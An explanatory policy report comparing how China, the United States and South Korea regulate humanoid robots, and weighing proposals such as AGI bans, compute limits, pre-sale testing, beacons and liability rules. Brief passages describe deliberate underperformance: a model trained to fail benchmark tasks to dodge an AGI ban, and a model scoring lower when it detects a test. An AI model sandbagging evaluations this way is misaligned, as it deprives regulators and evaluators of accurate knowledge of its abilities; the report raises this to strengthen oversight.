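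Other agencies regulate particular machines, such as cars and medical robots. No federal safety rule appears to deal specifically with the autonomy of a general-purpose robot. The FCC mentions working at a distance from an operator in its definition, but only to decide which imports the listing covers.

South Korea's workplace law is more specific but has no standard for humanoids. Its safety rules generally require a fence around an industrial robot while it operates. An employer can leave out the fence if the robot meets a Korean or international safety standard, which is how collaborative arms work beside people. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that Park Ji-hoon, an adviser at the law firm Hwawoo, said no finalised standard allows this for humanoids, and that two-legged robots don't clearly fit the legal definition of an industrial robot.

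An employer who puts a humanoid among workers therefore can't be sure what counts as adequate protection. If protection is inadequate and a worker dies, the responsible executive can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. Park expects investigators to ask whether the company should have foreseen and removed the danger, even when the robot's AI made the decision.

### Would either country catch a very capable domestic robot?

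The two systems overlap surprisingly little in what they control.

| What the rules control | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Licences for some exports | New foreign-made models blocked |
| Security | Mandatory standards planned | Foreign origin treated as a risk |
| Physical safety | Voluntary standards, with mandatory ones planned | General workplace and consumer law |
| Emotional influence | Recommendations, with a mandatory standard planned | No federal rule specific to robots |
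| Capability | Voluntary minimums, and extra supervision recommended for high autonomy | No limit specific to robots |

Suppose an American company builds a humanoid in Ohio, mostly from American parts, and gives it an on-board model that matches people at most mental work. The Covered List would not apply, because the robot is not foreign-produced. The company would still need ordinary FCC authorisation, but that process examines the robot's radio emissions, not its AI. The state AI laws would apply to the model's developer only if the model exceeded their compute threshold. Otherwise, the company could sell the robot without showing anyone how the AI behaves.

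A similar robot built and sold in China would face more rules, particularly after the mandatory standards take effect. It might have to carry an identity code, keep identifying itself as a robot and offer a switch for its emotional features. These rules would apply equally to a much less capable humanoid. Only the science ministry's guidelines call for closer supervision as autonomy increases, and they are not binding. China's general AI rules might also apply to some of what the robot says or does.

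In the United States, a new foreign-made robot vacuum that weighs a little over 2 kilograms needs a conditional approval to be authorised, but the Ohio humanoid doesn't, no matter how capable its AI is.

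## What rules would general-purpose robots need?

General-purpose robots would mainly need tests before sale, limits that depend on where they work, and a named company that is responsible for what they do. The rules for drones and driverless cars offer models for much of this. A ban on AGI inside robots would go further but would be very hard to enforce, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

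The most detailed proposals come from Vermeer and colleagues, who mainly fear that a fleet of robots will be hijacked, and from Perlo and colleagues, who also worry about everyday injuries. Vermeer and colleagues concede that there are few, if any, ways to restrict robots' abilities without some risk to a country's competitiveness. Each rule therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify that risk. Inspectors also have to be able to tell whether a robot complies.

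### A ban on AGI in robots

One of RAND's options is to ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, self-driving cars and drones. These machines would instead use narrow AI specialised for navigation and their particular tasks. A companion rule would forbid an AGI from building or downloading a robot's controller unless a person authorised and supervised it.

The ban would prevent the use of robots that, once hijacked, could pursue the hijacker's goal without a network connection that defenders could cut. It would have no drawbacks today, because no robot carries AGI. If AGI arrives, the drawbacks would be greatest where there is no network, for example when a robot has to search a collapsed building.

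An inspector would need a test with a pass mark to enforce the ban. Legg's practical test has none, because people can always keep looking for a task the machine does badly. Suppose a law used a fixed list of 100 tasks and counted a model as AGI if it matched an ordinary person on at least 95. A developer could train its model to fail six of them, such as chess and writing sonnets. The model would then escape the ban, but the robot would be just as useful in a kitchen and just as dangerous if hijacked.

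Vermeer and colleagues expect some companies to comply with a ban's strict definition while sidestepping its intent. Their own version of a ban could allow this in two ways. It lets an AGI generate the narrow controller, so a small model could acquire much of the banned one's knowledge. It also applies only to the software that controls the robot, so a maker might put an AGI on a second computer inside the robot and describe it as an adviser.

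A law could instead name the abilities that would make a hijacked robot most dangerous, such as finding flaws in other machines' software or coordinating a group of robots without a network. Evaluators could test for each ability separately, and a developer would gain nothing by making its model worse at unrelated tasks such as chess. However, regulators would have to keep revising the list, and a model might score lower when it detects a test, concealing the ability from evaluators.

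A national ban also has limited reach. Chesterman (2023), in *From Ethics to Law*, argues that a ban on general AI in one country would be ineffective without an international treaty and a body to administer it. He notes that American stem cell researchers fell behind their foreign counterparts after the United States restricted their work in 2001. His argument applies better to research than to products, because a country can keep robots that break its rules off its own market, as the FCC's listing shows, even if it can't stop another country from building them.

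### A limit on the computer

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest giving a robot only the processing power its job needs. This is much easier to check than a ban on AGI, because an inspector can open the robot and see which computer is inside.

The limit would date quickly, though. If the densing law's 3.5-month halving continued, a lower memory limit would delay a given level of capability by:

*delay in months = 3.5 × log₂(old limit ÷ new limit)*

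Cutting the limit from 128 GB to 16 GB would make it last ten and a half months longer. To make it last three years longer, regulators would have to cut it to about 100 MB, which is too little even for Figure's 80-million-parameter movement model at 16 bits. The trend may slow, so a limit might last longer than calculated. But if a legislature took two years to revise it, models could halve in size nearly seven times in the meantime.

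A tight limit could also make accidents more likely. In Google DeepMind's tests, a large model resisted disguised harmful requests much more reliably than the smaller planner. If a maker couldn't fit a model with good judgment on board, it might move the planning to a data centre, which would add delay and give attackers a connection to exploit. An owner could also get around the limit by attaching a laptop to the robot.

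A memory limit therefore makes most sense for a robot that needs little judgment, such as one that carries boxes along a marked aisle.

### No more capability than the job needs

In cybersecurity, the principle of least functionality means leaving out any feature that a system doesn't need, so that an attacker has less to exploit. Vermeer and colleagues would apply it to robots. Makers would start with the least capable design that can do the job, and regulators would ask them to justify each added capability.

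Limiting what a robot can physically do protects people even when every other safeguard fails. For example, an attacker who hijacks a vacuum cleaner with no hands can't make it grasp anything. The limit has to be in the hardware, because if a maker sells a full humanoid with software that allows it only to fold towels, an attacker who replaces the software can use all of the body's abilities.

The economic case for humanoids is that one machine can do many jobs, and specialised robots lose much of that advantage. Suppose a workshop has eight jobs that each take an hour a day. It could buy eight specialised robots that each stand idle for 23 hours a day, or one humanoid that moves from job to job. A manufacturer can also make one general design in larger numbers, which should lower its price.

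Interchangeable hands would be a reasonable compromise. A warehouse could buy a humanoid with flat palms for lifting boxes, and a customer who wanted a robot with fingers would have to explain why. This requirement could still become a formality if regulators accepted reasons as vague as "household chores".

### Stricter rules for riskier places

Vermeer and colleagues propose stricter rules for more capable robots and more sensitive surroundings. A robot vacuum could work in most homes and offices with few restrictions, but it would face more on a military base or near vulnerable people. It would be banned from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved.

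Regulators could grade robots without defining AGI, based on their weight, speed and strength, whether they have hands, and how long they work without instructions. Regulators would still have to decide how much each factor should count, since a light robot with good hands may be more dangerous near a control panel than a heavy one without hands.

European drone rules already take into account both how autonomous a drone is and where it flies. Perlo and colleagues explain that every drone has a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight. Pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones must pass courses in theory and practical skills. Pilots of simpler drones need less training but must keep the drone in sight. Authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger to people nearby, which keeps costs down but makes false declarations easy.

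Permits for driverless vehicles can also limit where the vehicles operate. California can restrict where a fleet drives, and a British permit for driverless passenger services will cover only the areas and vehicles it specifies, according to the government's notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A humanoid can move between settings more easily than a car can. Its owner may take it from a shop to a school, or sell it to someone who will. The rules therefore have to cover how people use a robot as well as how companies sell it.

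Keep-out zones are the simplest rule based on place. Vermeer and colleagues suggest them for especially vulnerable sites and groups of people. A robot could recognise a zone from a stored map or a warning signal, but a home-built robot might not be equipped for either, so the site would still need gates and guards. A complete ban on robots in these zones would also rule out some of the most useful work, such as checking high-voltage cabinets, which is dangerous for people.

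A status beacon would help guards and passers-by tell which robots were supposed to be there. American drones already have to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, and Britain planned to introduce similar requirements in 2026. Perlo and colleagues suggest that remote identification could help regulators keep other robots within their approved areas. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the robots in a street with the signals on a receiver.

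Drones are usually outdoors, but a household robot that broadcast its location could show burglars which homes had one. It would be better to require beacons only in public places and workplaces. A missing signal would also mean little until nearly all robots carried beacons.

### A ban on armed robots

RAND's firmest proposal is a ban on producing and selling armed, generally capable AGI robots for any civilian use. The ban would have little downside, since few civilians have a good reason to own such a robot. But because it applies only to AGI, it has the same testing problem as the wider ban, and it would not cover a remote-controlled robot dog with a rifle, which could also kill someone.

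Vermeer and colleagues also mention the broader option of banning civilian robots from carrying weapons at all. That would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to look for the weapon. It should also cover weapons that an owner adds after the sale.

Even the broader ban can't cover everything a robot with hands might pick up. A home robot needs kitchen knives to cook, so the ban has to be combined with tests of whether the robot refuses to use them on people.

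### Tests before sale

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to require every embodied AI system to pass safety tests before the public can use it. Each system would come with a model card describing its training, test results, intended environments and safety measures. Auditors would check the companies. A national laboratory or private firms could do the testing, and the requirements would depend on the risk, so a children's toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine.

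Such tests could catch a robot that stops too slowly or obeys a dangerous request. They can't cover every situation, and Perlo and colleagues note that roboticists increasingly rely on statistics instead. If a robot handles a hazard correctly 300 times in a row, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 100 attempts. Testing 40 hazards this way would take 12,000 trials, which ten robots could finish in 100 hours if each trial took five minutes.

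A large company could afford that, but one failure in 100 is far too many for some hazards. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 100 times as many trials. Simulation could help if its results matched those of real robots. Testers would also have to keep some tasks secret so that makers couldn't train their robots for the test.

Repeating 12,000 trials for every weekly update would be impractical, so a regulator could require a short test after a minor fix and all the trials when an update adds a new kind of task.

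Perlo and colleagues also mention the stricter option of allowing only systems that developers can quantifiably prove safe. Britain's research funding agency ARIA is supporting work on this. A developer might be able to prove that an arm will never exceed a certain speed. Proving that a robot will never hand a child something dangerous would be much harder, because someone would first have to define "dangerous" mathematically.

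Britain's law on driverless cars shows how to limit a certificate to what a machine does well. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. The safety principles made under the Act must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Under one of the ten draft principles, a vehicle should drive itself only within its design limits, according to The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*.

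Writing the same standard for a home robot would be difficult. Driving has a licence test, a highway code and good accident records, but people need no licence for household tasks such as clearing a table. A regulator could start with tasks that trained professionals already do, such as lifting a patient, and compare the robot with a competent care worker.

### Monitoring after sale

Perlo and colleagues find existing rules unclear on who should monitor a robot after it goes on sale. The British act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to report on this each year. The government can suspend an authorisation if a vehicle breaks a traffic law or no longer meets the standard. If it only suspects either problem, it can suspend the authorisation temporarily while it investigates.

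Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents without assigning blame, which should make witnesses more willing to talk. Companies that hide or misrepresent safety information can face criminal charges.

A suspension takes legal effect when the government notifies the company, but an offline robot would keep working. The act partly addresses this problem by calling for measures that make people less likely to use a vehicle without knowing that its authorisation has changed. For a home robot, one such measure might be a certificate that expires unless the owner renews it.

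The British system is unproven. The government can't authorise vehicles until its safety principles take effect, and Parliament still had to approve them in October 2026, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

### Who answers when nobody is driving?

Perlo and colleagues ask who should be responsible when an autonomous robot injures someone. It could be the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. The answer is even less clear if the robot is old and its AI model is new. Drone and car laws assign responsibility in several ways.

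| Machine | Who answers for how it moves |
|---|---|
| Drone in the EU | The remote pilot |
| German car that can ask a person to take over | The person, who still counts as the driver |
| German car that needs minimal human input | The "keeper", who is similar to an owner and liable for injuries even without fault |
| British self-driving car with a person ready to take over | An authorised company |
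| British self-driving car with no such person | An authorised company, together with a licensed operator |

The British act calls the company an authorised self-driving entity, and it is listed in a public register. It must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving standard. Under the part of the act titled *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use*, a person in the driving seat generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. That person must still stay awake, keep the car insured and make sure children wear seat belts.

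Perlo and colleagues recommend a similar duty-holder for other robots. The maker of a home humanoid could be responsible for its decisions, while the owner would be responsible for keeping the floor clear and leaving the software unaltered. The role of licensed operator is harder to copy because the operator has to detect and deal with problems during a journey. A warehouse company could do this for its robots, but a sleeping family could not.

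A single duty-holder gives an injured person someone to claim against, but several companies may have contributed to the accident. Liu argues that "responsibility must follow control". Suppose one company built a robot, another supplied its VLA, and a warehouse removed a safety barrier to save time. If the missing barrier led to an injury, the warehouse should bear most of the responsibility. To establish this, investigators would need records of who supplied each version of the model and who configured the robot.

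A rule for makers doesn't bind an owner who installs an open-weight model. The British act partly addresses this problem for cars by extending vehicle-tampering offences to cover software. A robot law could do the same, and could transfer the maker's duties to anyone who replaces the model.

California already bars such an owner from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect in January 2026 and applies in civil cases to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The injured person still has to prove that the defendant is liable, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

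A bill that a Missouri Senate committee heard in March 2026 would go further and make the owner or user responsible for any harm that AI causes, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). That is reasonable for someone who has replaced the robot's model, but much less fair to an owner who has changed nothing and cannot inspect the robot. The bill would require developers to build safety mechanisms, but they would have less reason to build good ones if owners paid for the accidents.

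Compulsory insurance would help injured people when the person responsible can't pay. If 10,000 robots caused five serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million, the basic cost of insurance would be $500 per robot per year. Insurers could charge more for an altered robot or refuse to cover it.

Neither insurance nor the threat of a lawsuit would deter someone who altered a robot to attack people. Rules about which robots may enter a place are more useful, because guards can turn away any robot without a valid certificate, whoever altered it. These rules offer little protection in a private home, where limits on the robot's strength matter more.

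### Why critics rejected "electronic persons"

Another possibility is to make the robot itself legally responsible. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider this for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots might in the long run become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused.

This was one of several options in the resolution, which also stated that for the time being a human had to be responsible. The other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Each robot would have a registration number linking it to its fund, so that anyone dealing with it could find out who had contributed and how much the fund would pay. Makers, owners and users who paid in might have their liability limited.

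Legal personhood for robots has a partial precedent in companies, which are legal persons without feelings and can own money and pay damages. A robot with its own fund could pay an injured person without a long dispute between its maker, programmer and owner.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts called the proposal "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter, according to Euronews (2018). They argued that it would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported. They also thought it rested on a superficial understanding of how unpredictable robots are, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They thought it was still possible to hold people liable for robots that learn.

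The letter also objected that a legal status for robots modelled on that of human beings might give them rights that conflicted with human rights law. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a researcher who signed the letter, adds that the resolution defined autonomy too loosely, as taking decisions without external control. Even a very simple program can be said to take decisions, and people build and configure every robot.

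The critics of making robots legal persons had the better argument. A robot would have only the money that people put into its fund. If the fund held $50,000 and an injury cost $2 million, a cap on the maker's liability could leave the injured person to bear most of the cost. A fine might persuade the maker to improve the robot, but it would not make the robot itself more careful. Insurance and a compensation fund can pay injured people even if the robot is not a legal person.

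The argument has since resumed. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned in July 2025 that autonomous AI might cause harm for which nobody is liable. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission expected lawmakers to consider granting AI legal personality increasingly often if AI advanced quickly enough, but it called the option "perhaps radical" and doubted that any current system warranted it.

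Several American states, by contrast, are moving to prohibit AI personhood. An Oklahoma lawmaker proposed a ban in January 2026, partly to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. The concern has some basis, since Air Canada once argued, unsuccessfully, that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists five other states that have passed or considered similar laws.

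### Is slow government the main risk?

Liu considers the biggest risk of embodied AI to be governance lag, the gap between how quickly robots spread and how quickly public institutions can notice the effects and respond. He argues that this lag makes harms such as lost jobs and accidents worse, because governments can't reduce a harm they haven't noticed. He doesn't claim that the lag always does more harm than the lost jobs or accidents themselves.

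Liu divides the lag into three parts. Governments are slow to see where robots work and which tasks they take over. They are then slow to act, because labour and competition agencies were designed for whole jobs and single markets. Finally, help reaches affected workers late, often only after they have lost their jobs.

He proposes that large users of robots report regularly on their machines and workforce, and that certain changes automatically trigger a review. In his warehouse example, a review might start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. A warehouse where robot hours rose from 10,000 to 13,000 and worker hours fell from 20,000 to 17,500 would meet both conditions, even if it had dismissed nobody. A review could lead to retraining that the employer partly pays for, and a standing fund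 would support workers who lost income.

Liu says these thresholds are illustrative and that companies might manipulate the figures. His proposals also deal mainly with jobs and market power. But a regulator could use the same reports for safety, for example by starting an investigation when falls per 1,000 operating hours doubled.

Regulation can take years, and humanoid production is growing much faster than Britain's driverless-car rules have developed. The Law Commissions began consulting on those rules in November 2018 and the act passed in May 2024, but wider deployment is expected only from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

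Making rules sooner is not always better. Chesterman describes the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. In 1906, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars thought the main danger was dust. By the time people know the harm, control is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions flexible and reversible. That favours reporting, stop circuits and certificates that a regulator can change. These would be useful even if AGI were never used in robots. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to start now, while designs are still cheap to change, and to create dedicated institutions like those aviation has for safety, security and accident investigation.

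The case for banning AGI from robots depends more on timing. In 2023 Chesterman thought general AI was too remote to justify stopping research, but wanted measures such as a kill switch to become mandatory if the path to general AI became clearer. Legg and Hassabis now expect AGI within a few years, so it makes sense to develop the tests a ban would need before deciding whether to adopt one.

### One humanoid in three places

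No country applies all of these rules today. A system that combined them might treat a 70-kilogram humanoid with interchangeable hands, a 128 GB computer and an onboard general-purpose model as follows.

| | Warehouse | Private home | Power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Certificate for a marked area | Certificate for a list of chores | Banned unless approved for a specific job |
| Hands | Flat palms | Five fingers | Whatever the job requires |
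| AI | Small model for handling boxes | Larger model, tested for refusals | Narrow model, fixed for the job |
| Beacon | Lights, sound and radio | Off at home, on in the street | Encrypted signal to the guards |
| Who answers | Maker for the robot, warehouse for the site | Maker or rental company | Maker for the robot, plant for the site |

The limits are easy to meet in the warehouse because the job is narrow. The company can use marked aisles and barriers to give the robot the clearance it needs to stop. Trained staff can act as the operator and report falls and failed stops. An inspector can visit without warning and check the barriers, the robot's hands and its software version.

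At home, the robot works within arm's reach of people, so their safety depends much more on its judgment and on limits to its strength. Limiting it to a small memory would be a mistake, because it needs to recognise dangers that its maker never listed. The household has no trained operator, and inspectors can't routinely visit homes. If the owner installs an open-weight model, the certificate should lapse and the owner should take over the maker's duties, but nobody may notice the change until the robot hurts someone. A computer that accepts only signed software would prevent most such changes.

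A power station has few robots and already has guards, so it can inspect every machine at the gate. It could keep humanoid robots out by default and make an exception for work that would endanger a person, such as closing a valve in a room filling with steam. The plant would first have to show that a wheeled robot with one arm couldn't do the job. A humanoid might qualify if the only way to the valve was up a ladder built for people. The robot would still have to stay out of the control room, and its only radio link would be a secure channel for stopping it.

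The warehouse might later sell its humanoid to a family, who would want it fitted with fingers and a model that could do household chores. The robot would then need to pass the home tests before anyone switched it on near a child. If the law required tests only when a robot was first sold, nobody would have to carry out the home tests.
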